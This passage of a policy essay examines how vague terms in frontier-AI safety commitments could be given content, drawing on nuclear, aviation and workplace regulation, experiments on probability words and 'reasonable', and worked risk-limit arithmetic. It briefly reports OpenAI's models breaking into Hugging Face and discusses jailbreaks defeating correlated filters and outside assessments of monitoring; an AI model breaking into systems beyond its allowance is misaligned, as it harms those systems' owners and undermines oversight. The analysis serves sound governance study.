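Anthropic's first policy specified using 1% of compute for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. In October 2024, the company replaced the figure with a requirement to match the efforts it expects from potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can go out of date. The new requirement is closer to what matters, because an attacker's budget has no fixed relation to what Anthropic spends on training. But it is harder for an outsider to check, because it requires a judgment about attackers, whereas the 1% could have been checked from the company's accounts.

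Testing time before release has the opposite problem to compute, since a company can increase it without doing more testing. If two people have to test five models, each model waits longer and the published testing period grows. OpenAI's statement that its safety requirements slow releases could reflect thorough testing, a shortage of testers or both. Shorter periods are equally hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety reviews, and the company's reply that automation had let it strike a good balance. Automated tests can do in an hour what once took a week, but they do little to replace the slow laboratory studies and expert attacks that look for unexpected dangers.

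Anthropic's experience suggests that a time limit can make testing worse. The company finished evaluations three days late in 2024 and says the extra time improved the results. It also says that testing every three months had pushed teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, but would still have counted in full towards any total of hours or evaluations.

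Unfilled requests are probably the most informative of the four, because each one records what someone who knows the work thought it needed. A company could also disclose how many requests it refused, and why, without revealing its total compute. But once managers know that outsiders are counting refusals, they can discourage people from asking, or approve a request and deliver the chips after the launch. A low count might therefore mean that a team has everything it wants, or that its members have given up asking. Safety teams could also inflate the count by asking for more than they need.

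Talking to those staff privately would help tell the two apart. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company, under protocols that include discussions with employees. The announced subjects do not include resourcing, but an assessor who finds a weak safeguard could ask the people who built it what resources they requested and received.

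## How nuclear, aviation and workplace safety gave similar words a content

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and workplaces have spent decades applying words much like "adequately mitigated". They eventually attached numbers to these words, but most of the numbers are enough to settle only the clear cases, and an official or a court still decides the rest. The numbers depended on failure records, licensing powers and other conditions that only partly exist for frontier AI.

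### "Adequate protection" at nuclear plants

American law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now licenses these plants. According to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, Congress did not define the phrase in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and left the NRC's predecessor to decide what it meant in practice.

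For two decades the agency had no method for calculating how safe a reactor was. Its engineers made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection against them. In 1973 the agency's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, and in 1976 its expert advisory committee proposed the same figure. But the staff's proposal was stricter, because the staff counted an accident as serious if it exposed people to more than a set dose of radiation, while the committee meant something comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

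A study published in 1975 supplied the missing method, now called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts estimate how often each part of a plant fails, trace the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident, and add up their probabilities. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. In 1980 the advisory committee made a first attempt, which compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so the committee proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

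The NRC chose a different comparison in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. If ordinary accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the first goal allows one death per two million people a year. The NRC defined "near" as within one mile for prompt deaths and within ten miles for cancer. If nobody lives within a mile of the plant, analysts have to calculate the risk for a hypothetical resident there.

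These goals did not replace "adequate protection". In 1990 the NRC decided it needed no general definition of the phrase. It would judge adequacy separately for each plant and site, and use the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were good enough. It gave two reasons that matter for AI. The calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and the quality of a plant's day-to-day operation, which everyone agreed was vital, could not be quantified in the same way. In practice the NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately safe, but it can demand more if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard.

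Its caution about the calculations seems justified. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that has often challenged the NRC, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. If a licence had depended on a risk limit between the old and new estimates, Watts Bar could have gone from failing to passing without any change to the plant.

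The NRC's subsidiary benchmarks were also rougher than they look. It called a core-damage probability of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year "very useful" for judging its rules on preventing accidents, and had no objection to a 1-in-10 chance of containment failure for some new designs. A plant that just met both benchmarks would have a large release of radioactive material once in 100,000 years on average, ten times as often as the NRC's guideline for large releases allows. The guideline also didn't define "large release", so the staff had to propose a definition later. Although the safety goal policy was not a regulation, an NRC staff paper records that it influenced the guidelines for deciding which improvements to require at existing plants.

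### What the courts settled and what they left open

American courts accepted this arrangement, but they did settle whether "adequate" allows for cost. The leading decision is *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned "backfitting", or ordering safety improvements at plants that already have licences. The court held that the NRC must ignore cost when it decides what adequate protection requires and when it enforces that level, but may weigh costs against benefits for improvements beyond it.

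The judges also held that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and that it is not "a self-defining concept", so the NRC has to decide what it includes. They quoted an earlier agency ruling that the need for a plant's electricity does not make the plant safer. They then struck down the NRC's rule on backfitting as "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness", and suspected the agency of writing it that way on purpose.

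The NRC rewrote the rule to exclude cost explicitly, and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued again. In the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the group argued that the rule needed "objective criteria" to separate improvements necessary for adequate protection from those that go further. The court upheld the rule without such criteria, though it left the group free to challenge particular decisions. The D.C. Circuit (1975) had taken a similar view of the NRC's design criteria, describing them as "engineering goals rather than precise tests".

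The judges removed an ambiguity and left the regulator to deal with the vagueness. The Seoul commitments have the same ambiguity, because they do not specify whether a company may count its own costs, such as a delayed launch, when it decides that a risk is adequately mitigated. A drafter could resolve this in one sentence without knowing how to measure AI risks.

### "Reasonably practicable" in British workplaces

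British law lets employers consider the burden of a precaution, but it favours safety. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The mine's owners had a duty to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that they had to compare the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. They could forgo the precautions only if they proved that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Since 1974, British employers in general have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable".

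Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people work beside a machine, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of dying in an accident with it. A guard that lasts 20 years would reduce the chance to 1 in 20,000. On average, it would prevent

50 × 20 × (1/5,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.15 deaths

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard's benefit is worth £300,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the employer to buy the guard only if it cost less than that. Under the Edwards test, the employer must buy it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but the judgment did not specify a multiple. If "grossly" means more than three times, the employer has to spend up to £900,000, and if it means more than ten times, up to £3 million. Whether the employer must buy a £1.5 million guard therefore depends on which multiple applies.

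The value of preventing a death is also a choice. The NRC recounts that the American advisory committee's 1980 proposal suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death but up to $5 million to prevent an early death. The Edwards test therefore makes a formula possible, but people still have to choose two of its numbers. The test is more reliable as a rule for cases of doubt, which requires an employer to add the safeguard unless it can show that the cost is out of all proportion.

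Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces, later set limits on this weighing. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. It treats a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer has to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the same 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million figures for risk to the public from the British nuclear industry.

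HSE partly addressed the question of what risks may be imposed on whom by setting a stricter limit for the public than for workers. Workers know about the risk, are paid to take it and have some say in how their workplace operates, whereas people who live next door may get nothing. The factor of ten between the limits was a judgement about fairness, which HSE could not have derived from accident statistics. Publishing it as a number let people who disagreed see exactly what they were objecting to.

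The two limits also leave a middle region where the test is whether reducing the risk further is "reasonably practicable". For a member of the public, this region covers a hundredfold range of risk, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes how the test is applied to nuclear plants. The operator argues in a safety case that further reductions would cost too much, and the regulator judges each plant individually.

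### "Extremely improbable" in aviation

Aviation went furthest towards replacing a phrase with a number. American rules require that any failure which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must be "extremely improbable". Koessler and colleagues cite the American regulator's figure for this, which is no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The usual derivation has three steps:

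1. Past records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's own systems, which makes one per ten million hours.
3. Engineers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 different failure conditions that could cause such an accident, and divided the total equally among them.

The result is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

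The first two steps depend on records, but the figure of 100 failure conditions is a convenient round number. If engineers had assumed 1,000, each would have had to stay below one in ten billion. The derivation also assumes that new aircraft should be at least as safe as the old ones, which is a decision about how much risk to accept. Few people objected, presumably because passengers were already flying at that level of risk.

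Most people would probably accept that a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour is "extremely improbable", the phrase that the figure replaced. If airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year each over 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours, and such a failure has about a 9% chance of happening even once in that time.

Engineers calculate such a rate from the failure rates of parts. They cannot confirm it by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. If three systems can each control the aircraft, each fails once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours, the true rate is 10,000 times as high.

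Aviation regulators do not extend their numerical limits on the probability of failure to software. Software does not wear out at a steady rate as a pump does. A programming error produces the same fault whenever the same conditions arise, so three identical copies of a program will all produce it together. Regulators therefore ask for more rigorous development and checking where a fault would be more dangerous. An AI model resembles software more than a pump, so copying aviation's treatment of software would mean adopting a standard for careful work, not a one-in-a-billion limit on the probability of failure.

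### "Significant risk" and the benzene case

The US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision concerned a limit that was exact from the start. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene, which can cause leukaemia, from ten parts per million of workplace air to one. The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to show that workers faced a "significant" risk under the old limit. The justices explained that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. The D.C. Circuit later quoted this passage in the first backfitting case.

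The justices replaced one vague word with another, but they added two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour that contained benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The justices left OSHA to decide where between those odds a risk becomes significant.

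The risks in the two examples differ by a factor of a million, but one is the risk from a single drink and the other is the risk from a habit. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 45 years has about 82,000 drinks, and at one in a billion each, their total risk is about 1 in 12,000. Over a working lifetime, the clearly insignificant risk is therefore only about 12 times smaller than the significant one.

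OSHA came to treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of death over a 45-year working life as significant. HSE's upper limit for workers is also one in a thousand, but per year, which over 45 years gives about a 4.4% chance of death, or 44 times OSHA's figure. OSHA's figure marks the point where regulation may begin, while HSE's marks the point where work must normally stop, so the gap doesn't show that Britain is less careful. But a company that promised to keep risk "below one in a thousand, in line with workplace safety practice" could mean either figure.

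### What the numbers depended on

Five conditions seem to have made numbers usable in these fields: records of failure, a unit of exposure, a system with known limits, an authority that could refuse permission, and a habit of revising the rules after accidents. Not every regime had all five at the start.

Aviation's figure began with a count of accidents. Nuclear analysts had very few accidents to count, so they estimated the chance of one from the records of pumps, valves and other parts. AI companies could try the same approach even though no AI catastrophe has happened, but their records may not carry over from one model to the next. A familiar valve will probably fail about as often in a new reactor as in an old one, while a new model may get round a filter in ways its predecessor did not. It is also hard to show that safeguards fail independently. Two filters that each miss 1% of dangerous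 requests would together miss only one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one in 100 if the same jailbreaks defeated both.

Reactor analysts could misjudge a system's reliability even with records to consult. General Electric's plants have a backup system for shutting down the reactor, which analysts rated as highly reliable in their risk assessments. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it performed much worse in practice. Operators could at least discover this by using the system. AI companies have no such record for a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help, only the inconclusive trial of novices doing laboratory work.

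AI has several possible units of exposure, including the request, the task, the user and the year, and each suits some risks. A failure rate per request works for a filter, and a rate per task works for a model that strays outside its instructions. But a failure rate that would be impressive per flight hour in aviation may be poor per request in AI. If a model handled two billion requests a day and one in a billion led to serious harm, there would be two such cases daily. An hour's flight can also kill only so many people, whereas the harm from one dangerous answer has no comparable limit. If someone steals a copy of the model, the company can't count the requests made to that copy.

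That missing upper limit is the main concern of *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who think artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. They point out that a bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, and that bridge builders can estimate both success and failure fairly well. Developers of frontier AI cannot, because they discover some of their systems' abilities only after building them. They think any list of foreseeable dangers will omit some that matter.

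Deliberate attackers make this worse, since they look for whatever the list omitted. In 1980 an advisory committee to nuclear regulators named sabotage, along with earthquakes, as a reason nobody could confidently show that the melting of a reactor's fuel was much rarer than once in 10,000 years. Sabotage is only one of many causes of reactor accidents, whereas misuse by attackers is one of the main risks that AI safety frameworks exist to prevent, so the part of the risk that nuclear analysts found hardest to quantify is much larger for AI.

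Even without any scientific progress, legislators could create an authority with the power to refuse permission for AI models. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor. In a 1961 case that the D.C. Circuit relied on, the Supreme Court observed that a power company was building its plant at its own risk, since it might never get permission to run it and could not use the money it had spent as an argument for permission. None of the European or American laws described earlier requires a company to get a licence before it releases a model, so a company that has just paid for an expensive training run judges for itself whether the model is safe enough to sell.

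The older safety regimes got much of their content from revisions made after accidents. Three Mile Island led to the nuclear safety goals, and Behrens and Özcan note that the United States first introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed. AI companies have begun to revise their rules after incidents, as OpenAI promised to do when its models broke into Hugging Face. But such a revision, like a negligence ruling, comes only after the harm, which is too late if the first accident kills a very large number of people.

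### The dispute over borrowing these methods

Behrens and Özcan want AI regulators to borrow freely from other industries. They compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, companies have to demonstrate that their products meet it, and outsiders inspect them repeatedly. AI companies, by contrast, mostly govern themselves, using loosely defined conditions and responses. Behrens and Özcan see no reason to wait for an AI disaster before adopting what other industries learned from theirs.

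They explain persuasively who decides and who has to prove what, but they overstate how firm the numbers are. They write that the NRC requires operators to show a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC's own history describes that figure as a benchmark and records the Commission's instruction that such objectives "are not to be imposed as requirements themselves". They also report that France uses a limit ten times stricter than the American one. Two experienced regulators chose different figures for similar reactors, which suggests that even good data left them plenty to decide.

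Koessler and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that stating how much risk is too much would help companies spend their safety budgets consistently, and would make it harder for them to persuade themselves, after seeing a result, that the risk was acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a firm limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. A general-purpose technology also has benefits that somebody must weigh against the harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping companies choose their capability thresholds. This is close to how the NRC has used its safety goals.

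Collman and colleagues agree that AI lacks the known limits of other engineering, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if nobody understands the risk, an honest assessment will give a wide uncertainty range, and the company should publish that range even if it is partly a guess. They cite NASA, which often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. They also want the estimate to cover dangers nobody has thought of, since mature industries assume they have probably missed something.

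Writing a guess as a fraction does not turn it into knowledge, and readers may forget how weak the guess was. The nuclear regulator partly addresses this by comparing the mean of the estimates with its goals and requiring analysts to describe the uncertainties. Suppose a company thinks its model's yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 1 in 200, because the higher figure accounts for nearly all of it. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company would have to hold the model back until it could rule out the higher figure. The guess would still be poor evidence of the true risk, but the company could not treat its uncertainty as evidence of safety.

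This remedy needs somebody to check the estimate, because a company could pass by declaring the worse figure very unlikely. Reviewers would have to judge whether its reasons were good enough, as nuclear regulators judged reactors before they had any probabilities. From 1954, the American agency had to find that protection was adequate before it licensed a reactor, 21 years before anyone published a method for calculating the risk. AI regulators could likewise begin by requiring companies to prove their case to someone who can refuse them, and add numbers as the evidence improves.

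## Experiments on how people and language models read vague terms

Aviation regulators gave engineers and inspectors a shared meaning for "extremely improbable" by equating it with one in a billion per flight hour. Psychologists have found that without such a figure, readers' interpretations of the same probability word differ by tens of percentage points, and that printing an official range beside the word removes only part of the disagreement. Fewer experiments have studied "reasonable", which is closer to "adequately" because it also expresses a judgement about what is good enough.

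### "Serious possibility"

The best-known example is an anecdote from Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, an American intelligence report concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had approved the wording. A few days later, a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

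The Board had therefore agreed on a sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was more likely than not, and its members learned this only because an outsider asked. The companies that accepted the words "severe" and "intolerable" at Seoul may also disagree about what they mean without knowing it.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to give such phrases numerical meanings. They started with eleven phrases, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so their second table had only five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not", at 7%, give or take about 5. No phrase covered a 15% chance, because "probably not" began at about 20%.

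Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected. One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent rejected that but agreed with them that many readers take only a general impression from a report and may miss a writer's careful choice of words. He dropped the idea of printing the table in every report.

Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent thought "serious possibility" was a particularly bad phrase because "possible" covers anything between impossibility and certainty, and no adjective can turn that range into odds.

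### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a table defining its probability words. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers follow these definitions. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability and gave the lowest and highest values they considered plausible.

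One group saw only the words, and a second could open the official table at any time. A third saw the official range printed beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

The share of best estimates that fell outside the official limits was 53% in the two groups without printed ranges and 41% in the two groups with them. The errors were towards the middle of the scale, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without printed ranges, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". With them it fell to 17%, still well above the 10% limit printed next to the term.

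Most of the spread in the volunteers' answers probably comes from the words. Some of the sentences were hard to follow, such as one in which it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent, but the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same word. Volunteers might also have reported their own beliefs about the climate instead of what the authors meant, but the researchers found no consistent link between the answers and the volunteers' attitudes to the environment.

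The official table helped only a little. Among volunteers who could consult it, 13.5% of the ranges they gave for the four words fell entirely within the official limits, compared with 6.1% among those who saw only the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues also observe that people often ignore such guidelines. This is discouraging for safety frameworks that define terms in a footnote or an appendix, as OpenAI does with "severe harm".

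Volunteers gave narrower ranges when the printed range was narrower. For "very likely", the gap between a volunteer's lowest and highest values averaged about 23 points with the official range printed and 11 with the narrower one.

A much larger study, published by Budescu and colleagues in 2014, repeated the result from the Illinois campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the study, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the panel's statements as closer to 50% than the panel intended. About 27% of readers' estimates matched the table when they had it separately, and about 40% did when the ranges were printed beside the words. The printed ranges also brought readings in different languages closer together, which matters for promises that companies in several countries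 have signed.

Three in five estimates still fell outside the limits. A range is therefore worth printing, but drafters can't assume that readers will adopt it.

The description of the event can be vague as well. Budescu and colleagues found that volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea level 4 metres higher. The researchers suggest that the vaguer description affected how volunteers read "likely", though the two events also differ in other ways. If a company writes that its model is "unlikely to contribute materially to severe harm", putting a number beside "unlikely" does not make "materially" or "severe" more precise.

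### Fitting the scale to its readers

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, fitted the scale to how readers already understood the words. They took the meanings that more than 300 Americans gave the same four words outside any sentence, and set the boundaries where one word's typical meaning gave way to the next. They then checked the new scale against answers from Britain and Australia. Between 40% and 50% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 27% in Britain and 25% in Australia for the official scale, even though participants there had been able to consult the official scale.

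The new scale matches its readers better partly because its top category is less informative. On one version of the scale, "very likely" covers 65% to 100%, so a scientist who is 70% sure and one who is 99% sure would use the same words. That version also defines "likely" as 45% to 65%, so an event with a 46% chance is "likely" even though it will probably not happen.

Specialists do not necessarily share a scale either. Ho and colleagues compared the published vocabularies of the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence, which disagree on every phrase. "Very likely" means 80–95% in the American vocabulary and 75–85% in the British one, while "unlikely" means 20–45% and 15–20% respectively. Although both bodies define their terms, an analyst who carries a phrase from one to the other will misreport the probability. The same problem arises in safety frameworks when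 companies attach different death tolls to "severe".

### What people call "reasonable"

A writer who uses "likely" usually has a rough probability in mind and could state it. "Reasonable" and "adequate" may have no number behind them, so experimenters have had to work out what readers base their judgement on.

Tobia (2026) reviews this research in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and concludes that ordinary people treat "reasonable" as an intermediate standard, which mixes what people do with what they ought to do. In one of his own experiments, 48 people recruited online gave the reasonable amount of 20 things, such as calories eaten per day. For 17 of the 20, their mean answer lay between other people's estimates of the average and ideal amounts. People put average television viewing at four hours a day, the ideal at two and the reasonable amount at three. When Tobia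 asked 59 other people to answer as if they were on a jury, the reasonable amount lay in between for 18 of the 20.

A third experiment, with 217 people, used 13 examples closer to real disputes. For unexpected costs on a $10,000 building project, the mean answers were $2,500 for the average, $1,300 for the ideal and $1,700 for the legally reasonable amount. But across the 13 examples, when people judged what was simply "reasonable", their answers followed the ideal, and the average had no statistically significant additional effect. This is not strong evidence against the mixed account, because there were few examples and the test was strict, but it makes the account less secure for legal questions than for questions about television.

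These figures are all group means, which can hide wide disagreement. A mean of $1,700 could come from a group in which everyone said $1,700, or from one in which half said $700 and half said $2,700. The experiments therefore show what raises or lowers the average reading of the word, but give little evidence of how far two assessors would differ on the same case.

Jaeger (2021) tested the idea from legal economics that a precaution is reasonable if it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. In the first of his four experiments, 99 Americans judged whether people who had caused accidents were negligent. He told some participants that 10% of others in the same position would have taken the precaution, and told the rest that 90% would have. He also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost. In all four experiments, the verdicts depended on what other people did but not on whether the precaution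 was worth its cost.

A defender of the economic view could object that the instructions mentioned "ordinary care", which hints at custom, but real jury instructions do too. One exception was a small class of law students who were also taking doctorates in economics. Almost all of them applied the cost test when Jaeger tried out his materials on them. Training can evidently change which standard people apply, so a safety team and the public could each read "adequately mitigated" consistently and still reach opposite verdicts.

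If people judge "adequate" as they judge "reasonable", whether they consider a safeguard adequate will depend partly on what other companies do. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests and the ideal one lets through none. People might then consider a rate of about 2% acceptable. If the industry became careless and the average rose to 20%, they might accept a filter that let through 8%, though it would be no safer than before. Marginal-risk clauses make this shift in standards part of a company's policy, but the experiments suggest it could happen without them.

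Three studies in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* (Kneer, 2022) suggest that people's judgements of what was reasonable also depend on how things turned out. In an earlier experiment, Susan and Gary LaBine asked mock jurors about therapists who had assessed whether a patient was dangerous. The therapist made the same decision in each version, but 24% of jurors called the therapist negligent when the patient later became violent, compared with 6% when there was no violence and 9% when they did not learn the outcome.

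Psychologists disagree about whether this is a mistake, and Kneer doubts that it is merely a bias. Either way, a company deciding whether to release a model has to judge whether its safeguards are adequate before anyone knows the outcome, and people who would have agreed with its judgment at the time may disagree after an attack.

Ho and colleagues note that legal explanations of "reasonable doubt", the standard for criminal convictions, tend to use other vague phrases such as "firmly convinced". They think this is partly because a figure such as 90% would make the decision-maker more accountable and expose errors of judgement. A juror who convicts at 80% certainty and one who requires 95% can both truthfully say they applied the standard, without having to defend a number. Companies that use "acceptable" in their commitments without giving a figure also avoid having to defend one.

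### What computer models of language add

Julian Nyarko and Sarath Sanga used a computer model to compare how "reasonable" is used in large collections of ordinary writing and judges' writing. The model placed it closest to words like "prudent" and "sensible" in ordinary texts, and to words like "justifiable" and "realistic" in judges' texts. Nyarko and Sanga suggest that judges apply the term to a wider range of conduct, including some that is typical but less than ideal. If so, a company's lawyers may accept a safeguard that the public would not call reasonable, even though both are using the word as they normally do.

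Lucien Baumgartner and Markus Kneer trained a program to sort uses of "reasonable" in Reddit comments. It classed 53% as evaluative, 17% as purely descriptive, and 30% as descriptive with some suggestion of good or bad. This fits the view that the word mixes description with evaluation, although the percentages depend on the program's accuracy.

Studies like these describe how people write, but they do not test whether a chatbot would apply "reasonable" or "adequate" consistently to a new case. That consistency matters more now that systems such as *Machina Pauliana* use a language model to apply a law's open-textured terms. Linna and Linna count clauses about "reasonableness" among the main obstacles to using AI in judicial decisions. They conclude that current techniques help with narrow tasks but not with ones that require discretion. They base this conclusion on what judges have to do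 and did not measure how reliably any model performs.

Budescu and colleagues found that each volunteer gave fairly stable estimates for a word across sentences, but estimates differed widely between volunteers. Similarly, if a language model called a safeguard adequate in 1,000 runs out of 1,000, that would not show that other models or people would agree. A better test would be to put the same case to several models, reword the question, and repeat it with a definition or worked examples added. The climate experiments give some reason to expect that a printed range would narrow the spread of answers, but those experiments asked human readers to estimate what an author meant, not to decide whether something was good enough.

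### Agreement about a word and correctness of a judgement

None of these experiments asked people about "adequately mitigated" or "intolerable", or about how much risk from AI they would accept. The results for probability words should apply fairly well where a safety framework describes how likely something is, since it uses the same words there, but less well where it sets a limit on risk. A reader who misjudges "very likely" can look up the intended meaning in the IPCC's table, but assessors who disagree about "intolerable" usually have no such table, and somebody would have to choose the limit before one could be written.

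A survey could find out what limit most people would choose, and a legislature might reasonably want to know, but courts have refused to let ordinary opinion settle a legal standard. English law traditionally pictures reasonable people as "passengers on the Clapham omnibus". In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that evidence of what real passengers would have done could not establish what was reasonable, because that is for the court to decide. Popular opinion counts for more in American law, which gives lay juries a larger role, but jurors still have to judge the case themselves rather than guess what most people would say.

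Kent's report shows that shared definitions can make an estimate clearer without making it more accurate. Nobody invaded Yugoslavia in 1951. If every member of the Board had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an invasion, the State Department would have known exactly what they believed, but it would have been no better able to judge whether they were right.

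## Ways to make the terms more definite, and what each one costs

Drafters can make "intolerable" and "adequately mitigated" more definite without reducing them to a formula. They can set a numerical limit, name a point of comparison, publish decided examples or give the decision to someone outside the company. Each method settles one question but leaves another to someone's judgment. Numerical limits are the most ambitious method, and a worked example shows what makes them difficult.

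### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, and they describe a three-step process. First, a regulator or company states a limit, for example that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Analysts then map how a model could cause that harm. Finally, they work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit unless the company added safeguards.

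The company uses those capabilities as its capability thresholds and bases its decisions mainly on them, because it can test what a model does far more reliably than it can estimate how many attacks will follow. It still uses the risk limit as a second check. If the estimated risk exceeds the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

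A company that sets capability thresholds by intuition may accept a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Deriving both thresholds from the same limit on risk would expose the difference. It would also leave engineers free to choose their safeguards, so the limit would not go out of date when better ones appeared.

A numerical risk limit means little until someone specifies what it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is almost the same total. An AI company that sets a limit for each scenario could split one scenario into ten and allow itself ten times the risk. The period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months could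 exclude harm from a weapon that takes several years to develop.

Copying a figure from another industry doesn't settle how much risk to accept either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Which end of the range has to pass

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company estimates the risk of serious biological misuse of its model as follows:

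- Between 10 and 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt.
- With an unrestricted model, each attempt has between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of success.
- The safeguards miss between 1% and 20% of these attempts, and stop the rest.

Multiplying the three figures gives the expected number of successful attacks per year. The lowest values give 10 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one attack every 100,000 years. The highest give 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2, or two attacks a year.

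If the limit is 0.001 attacks a year, the low estimate is a hundred times below it and the high estimate is 2,000 times above it. No one can tell whether the risk is within the limit until someone specifies which end of the range must meet it.

The same limit and evidence can require either no safeguards or almost perfect ones, depending on whether the low end or the high end has to pass. If only the low end has to pass, the company needs no safeguards, because ten attempts with a 0.01% chance of success each give 0.001. If the high end has to pass, the safeguards can miss at most 0.01% of attempts. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need to run about 30,000 representative attempts without a miss.

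The company could use the mean, as the American nuclear regulator does, but the mean depends on how likely each value in the ranges is. If the three figures are independent, the mean is about 0.27 when every value is equally likely and about 0.03 when every tenfold increase is equally likely. The model fails in both cases, but by very different margins.

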